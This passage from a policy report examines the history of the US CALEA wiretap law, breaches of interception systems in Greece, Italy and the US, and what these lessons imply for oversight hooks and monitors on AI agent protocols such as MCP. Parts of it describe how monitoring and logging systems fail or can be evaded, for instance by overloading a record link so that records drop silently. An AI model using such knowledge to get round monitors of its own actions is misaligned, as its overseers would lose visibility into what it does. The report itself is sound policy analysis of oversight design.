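The licences didn't cover the work of switching the software on. Under CALEA, older equipment also counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for upgrading it, so carriers could legally wait, and many did. The five landline carriers the auditors interviewed reported that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 (39%) of their 4,135 older ones did.

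Activating the software could be fairly cheap. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay the carriers Verizon and BellSouth a total of $4.5 million, or roughly $2,500 per switch. Another carrier first asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified. Other carriers said complying had cost them about $24,000 or $33,000 per switch, though the auditors warned that carriers' networks were too different to compare.

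Congress took back more than $40 million from the carrier reimbursement fund in 2007. The fund held $5,037 at the end of that year, according to *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), a follow-up audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Two other large carriers, Qwest and SBC, upgraded their networks without any money from the fund, according to the FBI, so at least some of the carriers that had been negotiating for reimbursement could manage without it.

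### How many switches could police tap?

The deadline was extended repeatedly. The FBI supported extensions for carriers that shared their upgrade schedules and didn't delay upgrades where police needed them most.

| Deadline | Who had to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1998 | Telephone carriers | The FCC extended it, because no available technology met the standard |
| 30 June 2000 | Telephone carriers | About 1,400 carriers sought two more years |
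| 30 June 2002 | Telephone carriers, now including the punch list | 607 carriers sought two more years |
| 30 June 2004 | Telephone carriers | About 400 carriers sought two more years |
| 14 May 2007 | Broadband and some internet telephone companies | Who had to comply was still partly unclear |

At any given time, nobody knew how many switches police could tap. Carriers didn't have to report it, and the FCC didn't have a full list of carriers, because states license them. The FBI assumed that carriers that had stopped asking for extensions now complied. It estimated that police could tap 10 to 20% of landline switches, about 50% of older mobile switches and about 90% of newer ones, but the Inspector General couldn't vouch for these figures.

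The FBI then surveyed carriers, and 258 of them reported on 3,858 switches, about a fifth of the national total. Of these, 1,530 switches (nearly 40%) couldn't produce a wiretap that met the law's requirements. The Inspector General reported in 2008 that on 1,210 of them, the carrier had installed the software and turned it on but hadn't trained its staff to use it. The other 320 lacked working software. The survey was voluntary, so carriers that didn't respond may have done worse. An audit of the software alone would have passed most of the switches that failed, which matters for anyone planning a mandatory hook for agents.

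Where the new software worked, police often had the data within a day. Previously, carrier and police staff had to go to the switch in person, and the data could take weeks to arrive. But a wiretap with CALEA's features cost police about $2,200 in carrier fees, compared with $250 for a traditional one. Of 82 agencies that conducted electronic surveillance, 31 told the auditors that fees limited how many taps they ran. One California agency used traditional wiretaps instead of buying the new lines it needed to connect to every switch of two local carriers, which would have cost about $292,500.

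By 2004, most wiretapping had shifted from landlines to portable devices, which were involved in 88% of the wiretaps authorised that year. The FBI still planned to spend its remaining $45 million on landlines, and the auditors told it to reconsider. In October 2004 the FBI described 23 wiretaps that had failed, none of which involved a landline. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service for mobile phones that some carriers had launched before they had a way to tap it.

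A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an order to comply, but by 2006 the FBI had never asked for such an order. An industry representative took this as proof that police had never lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure to comply. The FBI replied that it couldn't sue carriers that had extensions. Local police said they didn't bother to get a wiretap order if they already knew the carrier couldn't carry it out. The police explanation seems the most believable, and it means we can't infer much from the lack of lawsuits about how often wiretaps were impossible.

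### Broadband and internet telephony

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to the internet. The law exempted information services, but it let the FCC cover a service that replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if doing so was in the public interest. In August 2005 the FCC decided that broadband had replaced the phone line people once used to dial up to the internet, and that internet telephony had replaced ordinary calls, so it applied CALEA to the parts of those services that carry communications.

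Universities, libraries and technology companies challenged the decision and lost by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge Sentelle found the FCC's reading of the law reasonable. Judge Edwards dissented, writing that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", as CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reported. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also said the ruling went against Congress's intent. Opponents questioned the need for the mandate too, as courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

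The FCC gave the newly covered companies until 14 May 2007 to comply and made them pay for their own equipment. It declined to create a national surcharge to recover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). As the deadline passed, Bradner (2007), a technology columnist, wrote that it was "still less than clear just who has to comply".

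A small company could hire a "trusted third party", a firm that runs wiretaps on a carrier's behalf and keeps the records. One internet telephone company told the Inspector General that it had agreed to pay such a firm about $100,000 to develop its system, another $14,000 to $15,000 a month, and $2,000 for each wiretap. That comes to at least $268,000 in the first year, before any wiretaps. None of the internet telephone companies the auditors interviewed had by then received a wiretap request for their internet telephone service.

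Paying for a system didn't guarantee that it worked. Between 2005 and 2007, an FBI team tested systems at 12 companies that used newer technologies. The auditors reviewed 50 faults from these tests, and 26 of them left the police with incomplete data. One system missed some of the target's communications. Another couldn't start a tap unless the target's modem and computer were already on.

Many services stayed outside the law even after 2005. The new rules covered internet telephony only if users could both call ordinary phones and receive calls from them. Services that connected two users directly, with no company managing the call, were not covered. Email and private networks also remained exempt, although companies that linked a private network to the internet could have duties. Agents that communicate directly over A2A are more like the uncovered calls than the covered ones.

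### Who had to keep intruders out?

For CALEA's first thirty years, the fight over it was mostly about police access. The duty to prevent unauthorized access got much less attention until Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into US carriers' networks and interception systems. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years earlier that weaknesses in telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation.

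The FCC's January 2025 ruling turned section 105 of CALEA into a general duty to secure networks and took effect immediately. The commissioners thought a carrier was unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second form of identification at login and fixing known software flaws. Carriers had to take these precautions across the whole company, because an intruder could reach the wiretap system through an ordinary office computer. The FCC also proposed rules that would require communications companies to write security plans and confirm each year that they had followed them.

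Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, opposed them. The FCC withdrew it in November 2025, after the change of administration. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's reasons. They considered the ruling unlawful because section 105 covers wiretaps in one part of a carrier's network, not how the carrier manages the rest. They objected that the previous commissioners had acted without public comment, five days before the change of administration. They also thought the ruling too vague and rigid to be effective, and preferred voluntary commitments carriers had since made, such as fixing flaws faster and sharing more information about threats.

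Gomez (2025) replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that "collaboration is not a substitute for obligation". The majority had listed security rules that carriers already faced under other laws, but Gomez pointed out that none of them had addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. Gomez had also proposed a new rulemaking with public comment to fix the ruling's defects, but the majority declined.

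The majority's legal argument is reasonable, since section 105 refers to a carrier's "switching premises". The claim that the ruling was ineffective is much weaker. By the majority's own account, Salt Typhoon used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and fixing known flaws was one of the precautions the ruling called for. The voluntary commitments are also looser than they sound, because the industry associations said carriers had taken some of these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk".

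Congress may also settle for voluntary standards. On 24 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create a working group of companies and government agencies to write security practices for carriers. Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that the group would have 18 months to write the practices, and would then review them every two years and after major incidents. Adopting the practices would be voluntary, as would certification by independent assessors.

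Cruz argues that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated, and CALEA's landline switches are a good example. Warner's position has shifted, or at least become more pragmatic. In November 2025 he criticised the FCC for abandoning "an enforceable, standards-based framework", according to Nextgov. Even modest bills can stall. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* that Democrats boycotted a meeting of the Senate committee Cruz chairs on 18 November 2026, leaving the fate of several bipartisan cybersecurity bills uncertain.

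### What would be different for agent protocols?

Letting industry write the standard kept police from dictating how networks were built, but it also left the FBI with one vote in each standards group. In February 2003 the FBI stopped actively helping to write a standard for mobile broadband because the group had rejected its suggestions several times. Some carriers still adopted the standard because no other official one existed. A regulator that joined MCP's interceptor group could easily end up in the same position. The companies leading that group want checks that suit their business, while an outside supervisor might want something else, such as an observer that the operator can't switch off.

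CALEA at least let those who objected to a standard appeal to the FCC and then to the courts. A company or privacy group would have no similar appeal if a law simply required operators to follow whatever MCP's maintainers published.

Slow rulemaking would be a bigger problem for agents than it was for telephones. The FCC made its final decision on the punch list seven and a half years after CALEA passed. MCP is two years old and has already dropped its sessions, which monitors could have used. A law that named particular fields or messages might be out of date before it took effect. The law could instead describe the required result, such as being able to reconstruct who ordered a payment and when. It would probably last longer but leave more room for disputes like the one over busy signals.

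Hooks for AI agents should be far easier to distribute than the telephone software was. Carriers needed different software for different makes of switch, and they told the auditors that manufacturers typically took 18 to 24 months to develop it. The MCP project could add a hook to its free software kits and reach most developers through an ordinary update. But developers would still have to work out where to send the records, what to do when a validator blocks a payment, and how to check that a request from an authority is genuine. Those jobs could be left undone, as staff training was for 1,210 switches.

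Compliance would also cost money, and small operators would be least able to afford it. The hotel chain could pay an outside firm $268,000 for the first year and at least $168,000 a year after that, though it might reasonably question why it needed one for routine purchases like towels. Someone who maintains a free MCP server in the evenings couldn't, and might stop maintaining it. Software is much cheaper to write now, so the $100,000 for development would probably shrink. The monthly fee might not shrink as much, because somebody still has to be available when an interception order arrives. A law could exempt small operators, as the FCC considered doing for small and rural broadband companies, but anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could then use an exempt service.

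CALEA's access and security requirements were both weakly enforced in its first three decades, but access received much more support. It had a deadline, which the FCC repeatedly moved, nearly $500 million in funding, and a team of FBI engineers who tested whether police received complete data. The explicit duty to secure the whole network came thirty years later, had no comparable budget, and lasted ten months. Lawmakers who wanted live access to agents' messages could avoid repeating this imbalance by prohibiting anyone from switching on the access point until an independent tester had tried to break into it.

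## How have interception systems been broken into and misused?

Spies, hackers and telephone company staff have all misused systems built for lawful surveillance, or the records kept alongside them. The victims in four major cases since 2004 included a Greek prime minister, Italian bankers and footballers, two US presidential candidates, and the FBI. Each case had a different weak point. Vodafone's Greek network contained interception software that nobody was managing, and Telecom Italia couldn't check on its own trusted staff. Salt Typhoon got into US carriers' networks from outside, and in February 2026 intruders reached a system where the FBI stores surveillance data. The Greek case is the only one in which intruders clearly used the interception software itself to copy calls.

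### Vodafone Greece: software that nobody managed

In January 2005 some text messages failed to arrive on Vodafone's Greek network. Vodafone asked Ericsson, which made its switches, to find out why. Ericsson discovered that somebody was tapping the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister.

Lawful wiretaps on these switches normally used two pieces of software. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain that one ran in the switch and copied the calls, and the other was a management program where staff entered each court order. Both kept a list, so an auditor could compare the running taps with the ones a court had approved. Vodafone hadn't bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 put the copying software into its switches, presumably because Ericsson supplied the same package to operators that wanted the feature. Schneier (2006), in *Greek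 Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the feature.

The intruders succeeded without any of these. Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own code in three telephone exchanges. Investigators later reconstructed the code, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines. It used the dormant feature to copy selected calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones, where somebody could listen to or record them. It also hid itself from the exchanges' lists of running programs and let the intruders turn off the activity log while they worked.

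The targets included the prime minister's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, journalists, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106. Nobody has found any recordings, so we don't know how much the intruders heard.

The tapping lasted about seven months. Somebody began registering the prepaid phones in June 2004, and the code was installed that August. The Greek government, however, dated the tapping from June, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017).

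The intruders were discovered after they updated their code on 24 January 2005 and accidentally disrupted text messages. Ericsson's investigators found the tapped numbers in copies that the switches regularly made of their own memory. They told Vodafone on 4 March.

Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. Its chief executive in Greece had the code removed on 8 March, two days before telling the government. The removal almost certainly alerted the intruders, and it cost investigators the chance to try to locate the 14 phones. In July an upgrade wiped the access logs on two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchanges. Vodafone also destroyed one exchange's visitor books after the usual six months. The exchanges' activity logs went back only five days, because Vodafone needed the storage space for billing data.

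Costas Tsalikidis, the engineer who accepted new software from Ericsson on Vodafone's behalf, died in an apparent suicide the day after the removal. Nobody has established that he was involved in the tapping, and the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece hadn't investigated his death effectively.

Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reported at the time that the authority complained, among other things, that Vodafone had shut the system down too soon to trace the hackers. Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and totally groundless".

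Buying the missing management program might not have been enough to expose the intrusion. The intruders' code kept its list of numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory, so the two official lists could still have matched. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, which an intruder in the switch couldn't alter. They also point out that calls to the 14 phones would have coincided with calls to or from the tapped numbers. Vodafone could perhaps have found this pattern in its call records, but phone companies generally analysed such data for marketing, not security. In the agent incidents of 2026, there were also plenty of records, but nobody was reading them for the right purpose.

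Greece's decree setting out procedures for lawful interception also came late. It took effect on 10 March 2005, about two years after the copying software was put into Vodafone's switches.

### Who was listening in Athens?

No court appears to have settled who did it. Smith (2006) reported in *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* that the privacy authority had accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the code. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but found no conclusive evidence of it.

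The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) suggests that the United States was responsible for the Greek wiretapping. An unnamed former senior US intelligence official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had put taps in the Greek network to protect the Olympics, with the Greek government's agreement, and had promised to remove them afterwards. The official said the NSA switched the taps off after the Games but left them in place, then secretly switched them back on without telling even the CIA's chief in Athens. Chris Inglis, who became the NSA's deputy director in 2006, neither confirmed nor denied this.

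Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official, William Basil, in February 2015. A prosecutor later proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. The warrant and proposed trial show that Greek authorities took the theory seriously, but they don't prove it. The anonymous official's account also doesn't fit all the dates, because the tapping of Greek officials seems to have begun just before the Games, not after them.

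If the account is broadly right, the Greek government gave an ally access for a limited purpose and had no reliable way to check that the ally had stopped using it. That would be more worrying than a break-in for anyone planning to give an authority live access to agents' messages, because stronger passwords don't keep out somebody who already has permission.

### Telecom Italia: staff nobody could check

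In late November 2005, an Italian woman received an anonymous envelope containing 24 pages of her husband's mobile phone records. They listed the calls he had made and received over two months and some of his phone's locations.

The husband complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which issued its decision in *Need for Enhanced Security Measures in Processing Telephone Traffic Data* (2006). Telecom Italia said its checks had found that nobody viewed or extracted the records in the two months they covered. But it couldn't rule out that its own IT staff had done so, because the system logged when they signed in but not what they did afterwards. The authority gave the company 120 days to start recording every operation, including viewing a record, in a log that nobody could alter. It also told the company to stop letting the same person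 run a database and decide who could use it.

Prosecutors in Milan were investigating a much larger trade in private information. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 173 Year 2009* (2009) describes an alleged network of telecoms managers, employees and private detectives, some of them current or former police and military intelligence officers. They allegedly took data from confidential databases, sometimes by bribing officials, and sold it to clients. In a related case, an employee of a multinational company said the company had used one of these detective agencies to investigate his private life before dismissing him.

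Giuliano Tavaroli, Telecom Italia's head of security, was the central figure in the company's wiretapping scandal. His office also received magistrates' wiretap requests, according to EDRi's *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006). CALEA requires a carrier's employee to activate each tap, but that rule does not protect against misuse by the employee. The Italian case suggests that the employee also needs a supervisor.

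The victims included politicians, bankers, journalists and the footballer Christian Vieri. It's unclear how long the trade lasted. The husband's records covered only September and October 2005, but magistrates found a huge archive on the computers of a private detective, Emanuele Cipriani, which suggests that it went on much longer.

The company's internal auditors, the Milan prosecutors and Adamo Bove all helped uncover the affair. The company's mobile arm had hired Bove to run Radar, a system that held information on millions of customers. He discovered that people could enter the system without leaving a trace and told the magistrates, then died in an apparent suicide in the summer of 2006. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, describes a case in Rome that also began with a couple's separation and led investigators to a flaw in Radar.

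Accounts differ on whether anyone at Telecom Italia listened to calls. EDRi reported that the company's own investigation found flaws in its wiretapping equipment and procedures that would have let someone eavesdrop without leaving a trace. EDRi also reported that Cipriani's files apparently included wiretaps. But Marco Tronchetti Provera, the former chairman, said that 344 pages of official documents contained "not one line that speaks of wiretaps by Telecom Italia", according to Fierce Network. The data protection authority's decision concerns only call records. The case differs from the one in Athens because the evidence for stolen records is much stronger than the evidence for illegal wiretaps.

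A separate case in Naples was more closely connected to the interception system. Blitz Quotidiano reported that police had accused Telecom Italia employees of illegally extracting call records, and that these employees worked in the unit that handled court requests.

The Italian government responded to the Milan case with an emergency decree in September 2006. It wanted to destroy the illegally collected files before anyone could use them for blackmail, as EDRi's *Italian authorities messed up by the wiretapping scandal* explains. A prosecutor had 48 hours to ask a judge to destroy the files, and the judge had to hold a hearing within ten days. But the files were also evidence, so destroying them could deprive defendants of their best means of arguing that the information wasn't secret, and victims of the proof they needed to claim damages. The Italian Constitutional Court struck down part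 of the law in 2009 for this reason.

About seven years after the investigation began, a Milan court convicted seven people and awarded the victims €12 million, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Cipriani received five and a half years in prison. Tavaroli had already accepted a sentence of four years and two months in a plea deal. The court also treated Telecom Italia as a victim and awarded it €10 million.

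### Salt Typhoon: was the wiretap system the way in?

The Salt Typhoon hackers had access to major US carriers for years before the public learned of it in 2024. That December, White House officials revealed that the hackers had breached at least nine US telecoms companies, as well as companies in other countries, according to The Record's *FCC plans vote to remove cyber regulations*. The US companies included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. T-Mobile said it had detected attempts and stopped them.

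Officials also said that a single administrator's account at one company could reach more than 100,000 routers, so the hackers gained access to the whole network by taking over that account. Biden administration officials said that ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates and requiring a second form of identification, would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier". Monitoring for unusual behaviour would have revealed it earlier.

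The Record reports that the hackers obtained call records showing whom people spoke to, when, for how long and where they were. In some cases, they also captured calls and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance, Senator Chuck Schumer and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

The link to interception systems is less well documented. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* reports that investigators concluded in 2024 that Salt Typhoon had breached systems carriers use for court-ordered surveillance. It adds that the breach let the hackers target the calls of Trump and Vance during the election campaign. The article names neither the investigators nor the affected carriers.

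It seems most likely that the hackers first broke into the carriers' wider networks and then reached the interception systems as one target among several. The weaknesses that officials described were in those general networks, and the carriers would have had the same routers, administrators and missing updates if Congress had never passed CALEA. The hackers also took ordinary call records, which carriers keep for their own purposes.

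The interception systems may still have given the hackers a ready-made way to copy calls, though somebody who controls a carrier's routers might not need one. They may also have revealed whom US authorities were watching. A Chinese intelligence officer in the United States would presumably want to know if the FBI had tapped a colleague's phone.

### What the 2022 report adds

In 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) commissioned a report from independent experts on carriers' other weaknesses. It became public only in November 2026. The report covers SS7 and Diameter, two protocols that phone companies use to exchange instructions for handling calls, text messages and roaming. Gallagher quotes its warning that US networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world".

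CISA shared the report with federal agencies and members of Congress but didn't publish it. EPIC, the privacy group that had defended the FCC's security ruling, requested a copy in 2024, sued in 2025 and released a redacted version on 19 November 2026. EPIC says attackers have exploited the weaknesses in SS7 and still do. A spy who could use SS7 might not need a carrier's wiretap system.

Senator Ron Wyden, whose office was briefed on the findings in 2023, argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. This is plausible but goes further than the evidence. A former US official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but both this official and another said the hackers didn't get in that way, so fixing SS7 alone wouldn't have kept them out. Broader standards might have, if they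 had also dealt with missing updates and poorly protected accounts. The FCC's short-lived ruling on such precautions came after the hacks.

The report makes Salt Typhoon harder to use as a simple example when judging interception mandates. US carriers had serious weaknesses unrelated to wiretaps, and the hackers could choose among them. The same facts are also a reason not to add a sensitive system to a network that its owner can't secure.

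### The FBI breach: a store of metadata

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its unclassified networks. The FBI uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. The networks hold data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation.

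The system also stores data from pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, which record the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it, but not the conversations. Two people familiar with the breach told Nextgov/FCW that it exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring.

According to an early notice to Congress, the intruders used sophisticated techniques and got past the FBI's security controls through the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. An FBI spokesperson confirmed that they had gained access through a third party. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm it, and the Justice Department's later notice to Congress named no suspect. That notice also didn't describe the extent of the breach, so it isn't clear how long the intruders had access or what they copied.

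On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident". The term covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security and other US interests, or that expose a significant amount of personal information. The FBI opened a criminal investigation, and the department started a working group to improve its defences and incident response.

The FBI breach shows that metadata isn't always less sensitive than content. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign intelligence service could use the data to decide whom to "cut ties with, or bring back". A list of phone numbers may be more useful for that purpose than hours of recorded calls. This weakens the case for agent oversight proposals that would collect only metadata on the theory that it's less sensitive.

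A regulator with metadata from business agents would have a similar problem. If it monitored only companies it suspected of fraud, a thief could find out which companies those were. If it monitored everyone, a thief could see who was doing business with whom across an industry. CALEA's rule on switching premises wouldn't help with either, because it covers the carrier's equipment and not where an authority keeps the results.

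### Four failures and their remedies

The four cases call for different precautions. The table pairs each failure with a measure that might have prevented or limited it, and with the closest equivalent for AI agents.

| Failure | Case | What might have helped | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability present but unmanaged | Vodafone Greece | A separate computer that checks for taps nobody ordered | A hook that arrives in a software update, which the operator never uses or checks |
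| Trusted insider | Telecom Italia | A log of everything staff look at, which they can't edit | A gateway administrator who sells a supplier's quotes to a competitor |
| Outsider in the carrier's system | Salt Typhoon | Security updates, better-protected accounts and networks divided into sections | A hacker who steals the login for a company's gateway |
| Outsider in the authority's store | FBI, 2026 | Tighter control of suppliers, less data and earlier deletion | A hacker who copies a regulator's collection of agent logs |

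Requiring a court order wouldn't have stopped any of these people, because none of them would have applied for one. Legal process restrains authorities that follow the law, so it has to come with technical controls that also work against people who don't.

A remedy for one failure can make another worse. If a carrier's staff can't be trusted, a law could let police activate taps directly, but then anyone who broke into the police system could activate them too. Sending all the data to a central authority would reduce the number of companies that have to guard it, but would give a thief one much larger target. Detailed logs of staff activity are useful against insiders, but an intruder who reached those logs could learn who was under investigation.

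Keeping records with the operator avoids only the danger of a central store at an authority. The hotel would still face risks from its own administrators, hackers and features it had forgotten. Most companies that keep detailed business records already face the first two, so requiring them to log agents' actions would mostly add to an existing risk rather than create a new one.

### What four cases can't show

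These cases show that such failures happen, even at large organisations with strong reasons to prevent them, but they don't show how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many interception systems there are, how long each has operated and how many intrusions each has suffered. Carriers and police keep most of this information secret, so the public can't count the undisclosed failures or the years without any.

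The way the older cases came to light suggests that others have remained hidden. The Athens intruders were discovered because they made a mistake in an update, and the Italian husband learned that somebody had taken his records because an envelope arrived at his home. Intruders who made no such mistake, or thieves who sent nothing to the victim, might never have been noticed.

Even known failures can stay secret for months or years. Vodafone told the Greek government about the taps in March 2005, and the government told the public in February 2006. CISA kept the 2022 report unpublished for four years. The Justice Department asked recipients of its notice about the FBI breach to keep it confidential, and much of what the public knows comes from people who described the notice to reporters or showed it to them.

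The list is also skewed towards countries where reporters, courts and parliaments can investigate. It contains two European democracies and the United States. A government that uses its interception system against opponents has little reason to disclose it, and its phone companies may not be free to.

Publicity can also distort the picture in the other direction, because the press reports a tap on a prime minister but not ten uneventful years at a small carrier. Someone who looked only at these cases would probably overestimate the danger at a typical company.

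Wiretap statistics don't show how often interception systems are broken into, because US prosecutors don't have to report intrusions. If lawmakers required hooks for agents, they could also require operators and authorities to report each intrusion to an independent body, along with the number of systems in use. The body could publish totals without naming the companies or revealing the weaknesses. After a few years, researchers could use those totals to calculate a failure rate, which they can't do for telephone interception.

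## Do monitoring points weaken a system, or only attract attackers?

Monitoring points can both weaken a system and attract attackers. A study of nearly eight billion web connections found that products for inspecting encrypted traffic often left it less secure. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models, and used it to steal passwords and keys. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents may not notice a break-in. The risk depends largely on how well the monitoring point is run and how many companies share it.

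### The case against built-in access

Bellovin, Blaze and two other US security researchers argue that CALEA has "made wiretapping easier for everyone, not just law enforcement". They also argue that Congress ignored experts' warnings and that the Athens wiretapping proved the experts right. However, one case can't show how common such break-ins are.

Three of the four also worked on *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the fullest version of the argument. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts wrote it in response to FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron, who wanted police to be able to read encrypted messages.

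They argue that building in access makes software more complex, and that every new feature can interact with others to create a weakness. Phone companies mostly use similar equipment and are more likely to have the staff to maintain it, whereas a mandate for the whole internet would depend on hundreds of thousands of developers implementing the feature correctly. Agent protocols look more like the internet in this respect, since anyone can publish an MCP server.

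Somebody would also have to keep the keys or passwords that unlock the data. Security engineers would normally store such keys offline, or split them among several people so that one theft wouldn't be enough. Police want data quickly, which makes both precautions impractical, so the keys become a tempting target. Abelson and colleagues cite the Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets.

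Police access is also hard to test because it is supposed to go unnoticed. A company can't easily invite outsiders to attack a feature whose use it has to hide from most of its own staff, as it can with a login page.

Built-in access can also undo a precaution called forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, software creates a new key for each connection and deletes it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't decrypt old messages. A spare key for the police would keep those messages readable, including to anyone who stole the key. A log has a similar effect. If the hotel stores six months of its purchasing agent's messages, a thief who gets into the log may be able to read them all, however well the hotel encrypted the original connections.

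How much of this applies to agents depends on who gets the access. A hotel that reads its own agents' messages needs neither secrecy nor a spare key for the police. Abelson and colleagues accept that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' devices, though they object that this is hard to scale up to the whole world. But they also apply their argument to systems that give police unencrypted data, so it would cover a regulator with a live feed from the hotel's gateway.

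### Can a monitoring point make a system safer?

Comey thought it made more sense to plan for interception while designing a system than to add "a patchwork solution" later. Abelson and colleagues replied that the police had never described what they wanted precisely enough for anyone to check it for flaws. MCP's interceptor proposal is better in this respect because the draft is public, so researchers can look for flaws before any law relies on it.

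A better argument for monitoring points is that they catch intruders, which is why many companies install them voluntarily. If a thief stole the hotel agent's access token and started paying invoices to a new account, an unmonitored hotel might only find out from its bank statement. A validator with a list of approved payees could refuse the first payment and alert someone. US officials believed that monitoring for unusual behaviour would have exposed the Salt Typhoon hackers sooner, and the researchers who reconstructed the Athens case wanted more monitoring in Vodafone's network.

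This kind of monitoring avoids the problem with secrecy, because the hotel's security team can know where the gateway is, test it and record who uses it. But the gateway is still one more program to keep up to date, and it handles every message, so it benefits the hotel only if it prevents more trouble than it causes.

### What researchers found when they looked at real designs

The evidence on how well companies build such systems isn't very encouraging. Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA tested telephone switches built to allow government wiretapping and found security problems in every one. They don't say how many switches the NSA tested or how serious the problems were, and switches without a wiretap feature might have had problems too.

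In 2010, IBM researcher Tom Cross reviewed Cisco's design for letting police intercept internet traffic through its networking equipment. Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010) reports that Cross found six weaknesses. Each was probably minor on its own, but together they could have let an outsider eavesdrop. The design did too little to stop people from guessing passwords or forging wiretap requests. It also kept no audit trail, so an illegal tap would have been hard to notice.

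Cross's review relied on design and setup guides that Cisco had published, according to Thinkst's *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010). The review therefore revealed design flaws, not a break-in at any particular company. Cisco told Route Fifty that it had corrected the problems in its own products, while Cross said that it had corrected some of them. Abelson and colleagues point out that several European carriers had installed insecure versions by then.

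According to OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010), Cross chose Cisco because no other company had made its design public, and expected similar flaws elsewhere. That expectation is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a company that invites scrutiny is unlikely to be the most careless. Publication also gave Cisco the chance to fix its mistakes. An open standard for agent hooks would have that advantage over most wiretap systems.

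A wiretap can also fail by missing what it's supposed to record. Sherr, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *Can They Hear Me Now?*, analysed J-STD-025, the US industry's wiretap standard, and found that a suspect could stop police from getting a complete record. The link that carries call records to the police had a small, fixed capacity, enough for normal use. A suspect could overload it by deliberately generating a lot of activity, without much effect on their own phone service, and the system would drop records without alerting anyone. Several wiretaps could share one link, so one suspect might ruin the records of others. The standard's designers had apparently not thought much about this, since they wrote a 24-page annex on delivering the content of calls but less than two pages on the link for call records.

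Sherr and colleagues also found, from suppliers' documents, that police with an order for metadata alone could receive the full content of a suspect's text messages.

The researchers tested ordinary US phone and internet services but not a live wiretap, because police and their suppliers don't usually reveal their setups. They assumed the wiretap had the highest capacity that the standard recommended, so a real one could have been easier to overload. They studied how suspects evade a tap, so their results are little help in judging whether outsiders can break in.

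Sherr and colleagues suggested giving each wiretap its own link and comparing the records with phone bills, but thought some of the flaws would require a redesign. *Accountable Wiretapping*, a later proposal by Bates, Butler and colleagues for auditing wiretaps, found that many systems still depended on staff being honest and suspects not trying to evade the wiretaps. Because so much is kept secret, outsiders can't easily tell how many of the flaws remain.

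A hook for agents could fail in much the same way. If the hotel planned its logging for an ordinary day's orders, an agent that suddenly made a hundred thousand calls might leave gaps in the log. Numbering the records would at least reveal the gaps, which the wiretap standard didn't do.

### What happens when companies inspect web traffic?

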